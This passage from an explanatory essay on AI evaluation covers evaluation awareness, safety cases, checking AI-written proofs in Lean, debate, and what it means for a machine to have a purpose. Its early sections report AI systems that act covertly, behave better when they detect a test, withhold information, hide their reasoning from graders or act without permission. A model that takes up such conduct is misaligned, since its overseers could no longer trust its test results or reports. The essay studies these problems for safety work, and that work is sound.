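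A simulation in the same paper shows how large the gap can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. In every test layout, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but in use they appear only half the time. One version of the agent avoids the lava regardless. The other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro ran each version 100,000 times in both settings:

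| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids lava regardless | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Follows the guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent failed eight times in testing, from which a statistician would have put its failure rate below about 0.015%. Its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that bound. Removing the guardrails from a few tests would have exposed the difference at once, whereas more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The theorem applies to a fixed testing regime, but testers can change theirs if they can guess what the signal is.

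Santos-Grueiro also uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that a real network can comply perfectly when a test is clearly signalled and follow a different policy otherwise.

### How well a test has to be disguised

Testers could instead try to make tests indistinguishable from use. Santos-Grueiro bounds the possible difference in behaviour by the amount of information that the signal carries. There is a simpler version of the bound. Suppose tests and real uses are equally common, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the system sees, tells them apart with accuracy $a$. The probability of any behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most

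$$2a - 1$$

If the guesser is right 75% of the time, the difference can be as large as 50 percentage points. At 51%, it can still be 2 points, which is 2 million uses a day in the earlier example. For the difference to stay within 3 in 10,000, the bound that 10,000 tests without a failure can support, the guesser could be right at most 50.015% of the time.

Language models can often tell existing tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. But the study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can do so may not behave differently when tested.

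### Evaluation awareness in frontier models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment on reducing covert actions, such as a model secretly withholding information from its user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against such actions. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

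But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers therefore intervened to make this awareness stronger or weaker. Covert actions became rarer when the model took the situation for a test and more common when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a model acts covertly 5% of the time when it takes a situation for real and 0.1% of the time when it takes it for a test. If it takes 94% of the tests for tests, the measured rate is

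$$0.94 \times 0.1\% + 0.06 \times 5\% \approx 0.4\%$$

A model that acts covertly 0.4% of the time everywhere could also produce the same 0.4%, but the two models' rates of covert action in real use would differ more than tenfold.

Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released that same month. In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the activations that represent this recognition and suppressed them. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, but generally no more common than in Anthropic's earlier models. That suggests recognising tests accounted for some, but not most, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. This inference is uncertain because the suppression may have missed part of the representation or disturbed something else.

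By early 2026, models' ability to recognize tests was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no serious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Counting such remarks is the easiest way to detect evaluation awareness, but it probably underestimates how common it is. A model can represent something without writing it down, as Opus 4.5 did with the fabricated search results. The percentages for different models are also hard to compare, because they depend on which tests the developers ran and how much each model writes about its reasoning.

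Models may also become aware of tests through ordinary training data. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. The internet contains many such descriptions, including most published research on AI safety.

### What testing is good for

A failed test is still informative. If models behave better when they recognise a test, then one that misbehaves anyway gives its developers stronger evidence of a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as telling the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead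 with tasks without asking permission.

Developers can sometimes also forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed a method that starts from each query's probability of failure instead of a count of failures. If the failure is one particular harmful answer, testers can calculate this probability exactly by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word. They can therefore measure a one-in-a-trillion chance without waiting for the answer to appear.

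The method then looks at the most dangerous query in the sample. Jones and colleagues found that as the sample grows, the highest probability in it rises in a predictable way. Write $p_n$ for the highest probability among $n$ queries. The quantity $-\log p_n$ shrinks by roughly the same factor each time $n$ becomes ten times larger. In this invented example, $-\log_{10} p_n$ falls from 12 to 9 between the first two rows, so each further step multiplies it by 0.75:

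| Queries | Chance of the harmful answer to the worst query | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in a billion | measured |
| 1 million | about 1 in 100,000 | forecast |
| 10 million | about 1 in 6,000 | forecast |

The rule of three would use only the absence of failures in 10,000 tests. The forecast also uses how close each test came to producing a failure, so it can reveal a risk even when no test has failed. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on up to a thousand times as many queries as in the original sample, including forecasts for requests about dangerous chemicals and for power-seeking actions. But the method requires the larger set of queries to resemble that sample. It helps with rare failures but not with evaluation awareness, because a failure that occurs only when the system detects no sign of a test would not be reflected in the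 forecast.

Santos-Grueiro argues that behavioural tests alone can't, in general, eliminate the hypotheses that evaluation awareness leaves open, and that doing so requires information beyond inputs and outputs. With the agent on the grid, researchers could look for an internal representation of the guardrails and suppress it. If the agent then started taking shortcuts, they would know that the guardrails had been controlling its behaviour. If it kept to the safe path and the suppression had worked, they could rule that hypothesis out, though the agent might still be responding to some other sign they had not thought of. Santos-Grueiro cautions that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust good behaviour rather than a shallow rule that happens to work in tests.

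### Safety cases

A developer therefore has several kinds of incomplete evidence and must decide whether together they are enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to make this kind of decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

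The argument is structured as a tree. The top claim might be "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory". Below it are claims that would together make it true, for example that the model won't try to cause harm, that it couldn't get out if it tried, and that somebody would notice in time to stop it. Each of these needs its own evidence. Unlike a collection of test results, this structure lets a critic point to the exact step that doesn't follow.

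In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had caused several security incidents, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

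The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, which correspond to the three claims in the example. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a training run. They also advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, since rewarding or penalising it could teach the model to hide what it would otherwise write. The guidelines apply only to training by reinforcement learning and don't cover later deployment.

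卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI requires a second staff member to look for flaws in each safety case and estimate the risk independently. That person writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new vulnerability later undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

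By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a working process. It was training its frontier models without live internet access and regularly had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. These attempts are a good way to find weaknesses, but a failed escape is evidence of a secure sandbox only if the models tried as hard as they could. Evaluation awareness could also affect how hard they try.

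OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its own safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess over four months:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' safeguards.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not produce subversion.
3. The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
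4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody could detect it.

These claims make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Evaluation awareness could make the tests in the second claim misleading, but the third claim's evidence from internal use comes from real work, which a model is less likely to mistake for a test. But both claims depend on people recognising subversion when it happens. If the fourth claim is false, a model could have attempted subversion in its tests and its daily work without anybody noticing, and both claims would lose much of their support. The pieces of evidence can fail for a shared reason, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, so three reassuring results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

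Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, also thinks that OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if the company fully implemented them. He doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks, which can include only those its writers have thought of. The written dissent is the best place in OpenAI's process to look for risks missing from the list, because its author can search directly for a dangerous system that would have produced all the same evidence, which is a member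 of Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishability set.

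## Checking answers one could not have produced

A developer who cannot rule out that a system is dangerous may still be able to use its answers if somebody can check each one. Checking an answer is a narrower task than verifying the system, which requires establishing something about everything the system might do. The check also doesn't depend on where the answer came from, so anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if the source is known to lie.

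Someone has to repeat the check for every answer, though, and the check covers only the answer. For example, the correct factors of a number don't show whether the system broke into another company's computers to find them.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Factoring 8,051 by trial division means trying one prime after another, up to 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers get longer. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core, and a laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second. Similarly, solving a Sudoku may take an hour, but checking a completed grid only means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

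NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers always have evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether a Sudoku grid, of any size, has a solution, and the evidence is a completed grid. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, some questions in NP have no quick method for answering them.

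The definition of NP requires short proofs only for "yes" answers, so there may be no short proof that a grid has no solution. Similarly, a critic can show that a bridge design is flawed by pointing to the flaw, but no single feature of a sound design shows that it has none. Most claims about safety are claims that something has no flaws, which makes them harder to prove.

### What Lean checks

A proof can make a claim about infinitely many cases checkable, because the proof itself has only finitely many steps. A proof assistant is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the writer states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. The writer can leave out part of a proof with the keyword "sorry" or assume extra axioms, but Lean can list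 any use of either.

The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem says what its writer meant, which is the specification problem again. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, trace one such mistake in a library of theorems about statistical learning. In gambling terms, let $X_k$ be a player's winnings in round $k$, and $F_k$ everything known before that round. The bets should be fair, so the expected winnings $\mathbb{E}[X_k \mid F_k]$ are zero. But the formal version also required $F_k$ to determine $X_k$, as if everyone knew the result in advance. Then

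$$X_k = \mathbb{E}[X_k \mid F_k] = 0$$

and the theorem covered only bets on which nobody ever wins or loses anything. Its proof could be perfectly valid and still be almost useless. The repaired version requires $X_k$ to be known only after the round.

A person looking for such mistakes doesn't have to read the whole proof. In a project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 items, but a reviewer needs to read only 14 of them to check what the theorem means. Language models can help, but not reliably. Qiu and colleagues asked six models whether 197 informal claims matched their formal versions. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly, while always answering "these don't match" would have scored 56%.

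The written proof that accompanies a Lean proof needs its own check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote an incorrect proof of the true statement that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x=0$, where the polynomial is 1. A chatbot asked to translate this proof into Lean used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but does not support the written argument.

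They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five because it uses a different argument. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs.

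### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that 42% of the published results came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

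OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

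More corrections have followed. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that the proof-checking tool OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu's group helped develop the tool, so the report is not independent, and a mistake in a proof can leave the theorem true. But errors can spread, as the sign error did. Leech and colleagues note that the model's result on Hilbert's tenth problem, about determining which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

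One of the model's most important claimed results, and one of the best checked, is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Somebody outside OpenAI successfully repeated the Lean check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than the claimed result.

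### Correct but not understood

A million lines of Lean code can establish a theorem that nobody understands. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists examined the formal statement and judged that it matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

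In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that OpenAI proved the wrong kind of existence result. The official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence results unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI has not established them. His objection would stand even if every line of the Lean code were correct, because it concerns which theorem the code proves.

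People may also miss what an answer contains. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed an intermediate claim in a November manuscript about how fast computers can multiply matrices. The claim concerns how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect duplicates in a list. It would end a deadlock dating from the early 1970s, but OpenAI had not announced it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The claim still awaits confirmation. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the manuscript's Lean proof doesn't fully cover the claim, and covers only a narrower version of the main result, for circuits that never divide.

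Liu reports that on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and published as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short note. Reading the proof at one line per second without a break would take 197 days. If it is correct, mathematicians could know that the hypothesis is true long before anyone can explain why.

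### Questioning a stronger prover

A judge can sometimes check a claim without reading a proof, by asking questions that a liar can't answer consistently. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Suppose a powerful prover claims to know the total of

$$g(x,y) = x + 2xy$$

over the four cases where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The true total is 4, but the prover claims it is 5.

1. The judge asks for a formula for $g(x,0)+g(x,1)$. The true formula is $4x$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. The prover sends $5x$ instead.
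2. The judge picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for $x$, say 7. The prover is now committed to $g(7,0)+g(7,1) = 35$. The truth is 28.
3. The judge asks for a formula for $g(7,y)$. The true one is $7+14y$, but the prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 35, so it sends $7+21y$.
4. The judge picks a random $y$, say 3, and calculates $g(7,3) = 49$. The prover's formula gives 70, so the judge rejects the claim.

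Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lie goes undetected at each random choice with a probability of at most 1 in 101. The judge could have added up the four cases in this example directly, but 300 variables would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases and still need only 300 rounds of questions. If the judge picks from 300 billion numbers each time, the probability that a lie goes undetected through all 300 rounds is at most one in a billion.

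Such totals can count the solutions to a logic puzzle, so the judge can also check a claim that it has none. This goes beyond NP, which requires evidence only for "yes" answers. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs work for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

The guarantee depends on an exact formula, random choices that the prover can't predict, and a judge who can calculate one value without the prover's help. Nobody has such a formula for whether a policy is wise. The honest prover may also need enormous computing power.

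### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides which system was more truthful and useful. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. A person who checked everything would have to judge a million claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the system disputing the claim picks the smaller claim it considers false at each level, so the judge follows a single path and settles one small question at the end.

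Checking answers through debate requires a debater to know which of its opponent's claims is false. In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that the honest one is confident it contains an error but can't find it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that small changes in these estimates don't change the conclusion. It is unclear how many real arguments meet this condition.

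The best-known experiments asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that people judging debates between other people answered 84% correctly, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024:

| Judge | No help | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
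| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

These judges lacked information rather than ability, so a debater could help them by quoting the story, and anyone can understand a quotation. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, including mathematics and code. Judges consistently did better with debate than with a single adviser, but they did clearly better with debate than alone only when they lacked the text.

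Later results are also mixed. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy in assessing claims about COVID-19 by 10% over a single adviser. It helped people who already accepted mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. The same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker system would successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. At a skill gap where the stronger of two chess players would score about 91%, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10% of the time when looking for hidden faults in code. Debate was the most promising of the four games, but a success rate of about half is far too low to rely on a single debate.

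### Training systems to be checkable

Developers can also train a system to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on primary-school mathematics problems in two roles. It wrote correct solutions as a "helpful" prover and wrong solutions that looked right as a "sneaky" one. A smaller model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones, while the provers learned to convince it. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the solutions. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

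Later systems have mostly used the checker to improve correctness. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in written proofs and rewarded another for proofs that passed the first model's checks. Rethlas, one of the systems that Liu describes, alternates between a generator and a checker. In Liu's example, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas reached a correct one in 44 minutes. But a machine can check a proof that isn't clearly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a colleague of its writer found one of the 722 manuscripts so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

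### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in December 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation for most tasks people care about. He hoped this would let people supervise AI systems on work that people couldn't do themselves, including safety research. The researcher John Wentworth replied the same month that evaluation isn't easier in general. The halting problem is a counterexample, since anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

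| Output | What people can check before use | What they may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Every step | A theorem that means something else |
| Bridge design | Known loads and ways to fail | A way to fail that nobody has listed |
| Ten-year policy | Its cost, its consistency and similar policies elsewhere | Most of its effects |
| Research plan | Its logic, its cost and earlier attempts | Whether the central idea will work |

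The formal proof supports Leike, since a computer can check in hours or days what nobody could have found.

Checking a bridge design is also usually quicker than producing it, because engineers know many ways that bridges fail. But London's Millennium Bridge passed its checks and had to close two days after it opened in 2000, because pedestrians' sideways steps made it sway in a way that design standards didn't cover. Bridge design also supports Wentworth's objection, since a cautious engineer can design a plain bridge that she can vouch for but may be unable to assess an unfamiliar design from a system that knows more than she does.

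The most convincing evidence about a ten-year policy arrives after ten years, and even then nobody knows what would have happened without the policy. Officials can reject a policy with an obvious fault more easily than they can write a good one, but this ability is less useful when a superhuman system writes the policy and has learned which faults officials notice.

Evaluating work can be easier than producing it and still be unreliable. Scientists can review a research plan in a few hours even if it took months to write, but their verdicts are noisy. When the organisers of a large machine-learning conference had two committees review the same papers in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

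Leike and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Checking an arbitrary answer can be harder than producing one good answer, but people can choose to accept only answers in a form they can check, such as a formal proof or a bridge made of parts whose behaviour they know. For a policy or a research plan, nobody yet knows what evidence to insist on, and rejecting every plan people can't check might mean rejecting the best ones.

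### Who checks the checker

Using AI systems to check answers raises the question of what checks those systems, which leads back to Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers. How much confidence each new level adds depends on whether its job is easier than that of the level below and whether it makes different errors.

Lean makes proofs easier to check. However long a proof is, people have to trust only the kernel (the program that checks it), the statement being proved and the computer that runs the kernel. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each of them to pass them all.

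Checkers of ordinary written proofs can get part of this benefit. It is hard to check that a proof has no errors, but easy to check a specific claim such as "line 40 divides by zero". OSVerify therefore uses one agent to propose errors and another to validate them, and DeepSeek trained its checker in a similar way. The second check removes false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), for example, an AI judge rejected three correct proofs of propositions about square numbers because they didn't also cover cubes, as a human proof had. The second check cannot find errors that the first one missed.

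Adding checkers catches more errors only if they miss different ones. Suppose one checker finds 20 errors in a long manuscript and another finds 15, with 10 errors on both lists. The first checker found two-thirds of what the second found. If it found two-thirds of all errors, there are about 30 in total. The two have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the checkers miss errors independently. If both overlook the same kind of error, hundreds could remain and the estimate would still be five.

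Different language models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Liu reports a case in which three leading models checked a number theory paper over 12 rounds and found no errors, while OSVerify found one by using a different procedure, even though it ran an older model. If each round had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, all 12 would miss it only once in 4,096 cases. So either the models had almost no chance of finding this error, or repeating the check added little.

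The 82.7% figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is open to the same doubt. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, drafted the reference answers, and a person reviewed only those it was unsure about. If both models confidently make the same mistake, the benchmark scores it as correct.

People can measure shared blind spots by planting errors in correct proofs and counting how many the checkers miss. This works even if the checkers aren't independent, because whoever planted the errors knows where they are. The count covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

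## What it is for a machine to have a purpose

Someone checking a system's answer wants to know what the system was trying to do, because a hostile adviser, unlike an honest one, deliberately puts errors where the checker is least likely to look. But people use "trying" and "purpose" for several different things, and a machine can have one of them without the others.

### Four things called a machine's purpose

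A machine's purpose can mean what its makers wanted, what its training rewarded, the goal that best predicts its behaviour, or a goal it represents internally that steers what it does.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that when the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse often ignored it and went to the top-right corner, though in some mazes it did go to the cheese. The paper also identifies eleven channels in the network (grids of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that track the position of the cheese. Editing these channels could partly redirect the mouse to another square.

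| Sense of "purpose" | In the maze |
| --- | --- |
| What the makers wanted | Reach the cheese, wherever it is |
| What training rewarded | Reach the cheese in mazes where it is always near the top-right corner |
| What best predicts behaviour | Often the corner, sometimes the cheese |
| What the network represents and steers by | At least partly the position of the cheese |

Langosco's team was studying errors of this kind, so the table gives the wish an ordinary maker would have had. That wish differs from the training reward, though the two look alike. A mouse that always ran to the corner and then looked around would have earned almost the full reward without satisfying the makers. The difference is greater in Wiener's bottle factory, where the program maximised productivity for an owner who wanted to stay in business.

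*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced terms that many AI safety researchers now use. The base objective is what training selects for, and the behavioural objective is what someone would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. The paper reserves "mesa-objective" for the goal a trained network uses when it searches among options itself. A network that tracks the cheese and turns towards it without comparing options has no mesa-objective, even though an internal mechanism steers it.

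### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system's only goal is the one that best predicts its behaviour. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People taking the physical stance use the laws of physics and the state of the thing's parts, such as the voltages in a chess computer. Those taking the design stance assume that the thing works as its designer intended, so they can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. Those taking the intentional stance treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act to get what it wants.

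Each stance takes less work than the one before but assumes more. The design stance fails if the clock is broken, and the intentional stance fails if the system doesn't act rationally. Trained networks are unusual in that the design stance is the hardest to take, because nobody wrote the design. Mechanistic interpretability is largely an attempt to recover one.

Dennett wrote in 1981 that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). On his view, nothing more has to be true of the system's insides. This goes further than treating the stance as a convenient shorthand, which many people would accept. He also held that if two different sets of beliefs and desires predict the behaviour equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

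He also denied that this makes beliefs a fiction. Martians who could predict the path of every atom in a stockbroker's office would know which keys her fingers would press. But they would miss that she was placing an order, and that the same order would have gone through if she had telephoned instead. The pattern is real, and only someone who takes the intentional stance can see it.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a character

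Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain in *Agents and Devices* why it is a borderline case. The rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so treating the thermostat as an agent gains nothing. It is also unclear what the thermostat would want, because the same switch connected to a float and a pump would seem to want a certain depth of water.

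The stance is much more useful with a chess program. Fully describing Leela's network takes 191 million numbers, but the four words "it wants to win" predict a good deal of its behavior. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even when it only reacts to the board without searching ahead.

With a superhuman player, though, the stance is better for predicting the result than for predicting individual moves. A beginner can safely predict that Leela will win, but she can't reliably predict its next move. If she could, she would play as well as Leela does. Sometimes the stance also fails outright, as when Leela's network ranks a pawn capture above an immediate checkmate. To explain that, people have to ask how the network works, as they would with a broken alarm clock.

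With a language model, it can be unclear whether a purpose belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. If a user asks a model to play a smuggler who is lying to a customs officer, we can predict from the smuggler's goals that he will deny the suitcase is his. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that ascribing goals to the dialogue system itself is inappropriate, though a character can appear to have goals to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

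By Dennett's standard, the answer depends on how much behaviour the observer wants to predict. The smuggler's goals predict this conversation but almost nothing about the model's other conversations, for which "play whatever part the text calls for" is a better predictor. Both descriptions can be right at once, just as an actor who wants applause can play a king who wants more land. The role-play paper concedes that the distinction starts to look moot once the model can act on the world. For example, a model playing the smuggler with access to an email account may offer a bribe to a real official.

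The case for ascribing goals to a model gets stronger when it keeps to one role for a long time. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language-model agents with lasting memories, including one whose goal was to throw a party. If we don't ascribe that goal to the agent, it is hard to explain what connected its many conversations that day or why the party gradually took shape.

### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently although nothing inside it reasons. It has to hold a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. For every sensible series of messages the judge might send, its programmers have stored one sensible reply. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

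Someone taking the intentional stance would predict this machine as well as they predict a person. If the judge asks about its childhood, it will tell a consistent story, and if he insults it, it will object. So by Dennett's standard it has beliefs and desires. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence, and that the judge is admiring the programmers' intelligence.

Dennett replied that nobody could build the machine. If the judge has a million sensible things to type at each of ten turns, the table needs $10^{60}$ replies for the tenth turn alone, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Anything that converses well must therefore produce its replies without storing them all, by exploiting regularities in language and in the world, which is close to what people mean by reasoning. So wide-ranging intelligent behaviour is excellent evidence that a system has the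 right sort of internal processes, even though having beliefs doesn't consist in having those processes.

The reply isn't enough to defend the claim that predictability is *all* there is to having beliefs. Block's example refutes that claim if the machine is even conceivable, and it seems to be. Small versions of it exist. Chess programmers have tables that cover all of the more than 400 trillion positions with seven or fewer pieces. A program that uses these tables will force checkmate whenever it can, purely by looking up moves that other programs worked out years earlier.

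Dennett's reply is sounder as advice about large, general systems. But it supports only the conclusion that such a system has *some* useful internal organisation, which may not be built around the goal the observer has in mind. For example, the mouse in the maze went to the cheese throughout its training, but an observer could not conclude from this that its internal organisation was built around reaching cheese.

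### Three mice and two doors

Several researchers have turned ideas like Dennett's into definitions that give either a number or a yes-or-no answer. A mouse choosing between two doors shows how these definitions differ. There is cheese behind one door, and the mouse can smell which. The right door is a few steps farther away. Three mice make this choice ten times each, with the cheese behind each door five times. One is a hungry mouse that follows the smell, one is a toy mouse wired to turn towards the smell, and one is a mouse that always goes left.

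**Agent or device.** Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description. A device reacts to its inputs in fixed ways, while an agent pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. Write $M_d$ for the probability of the observed choices averaged over all the devices under consideration, and $M_g$ for the same probability averaged over all the goals. If the two kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

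$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

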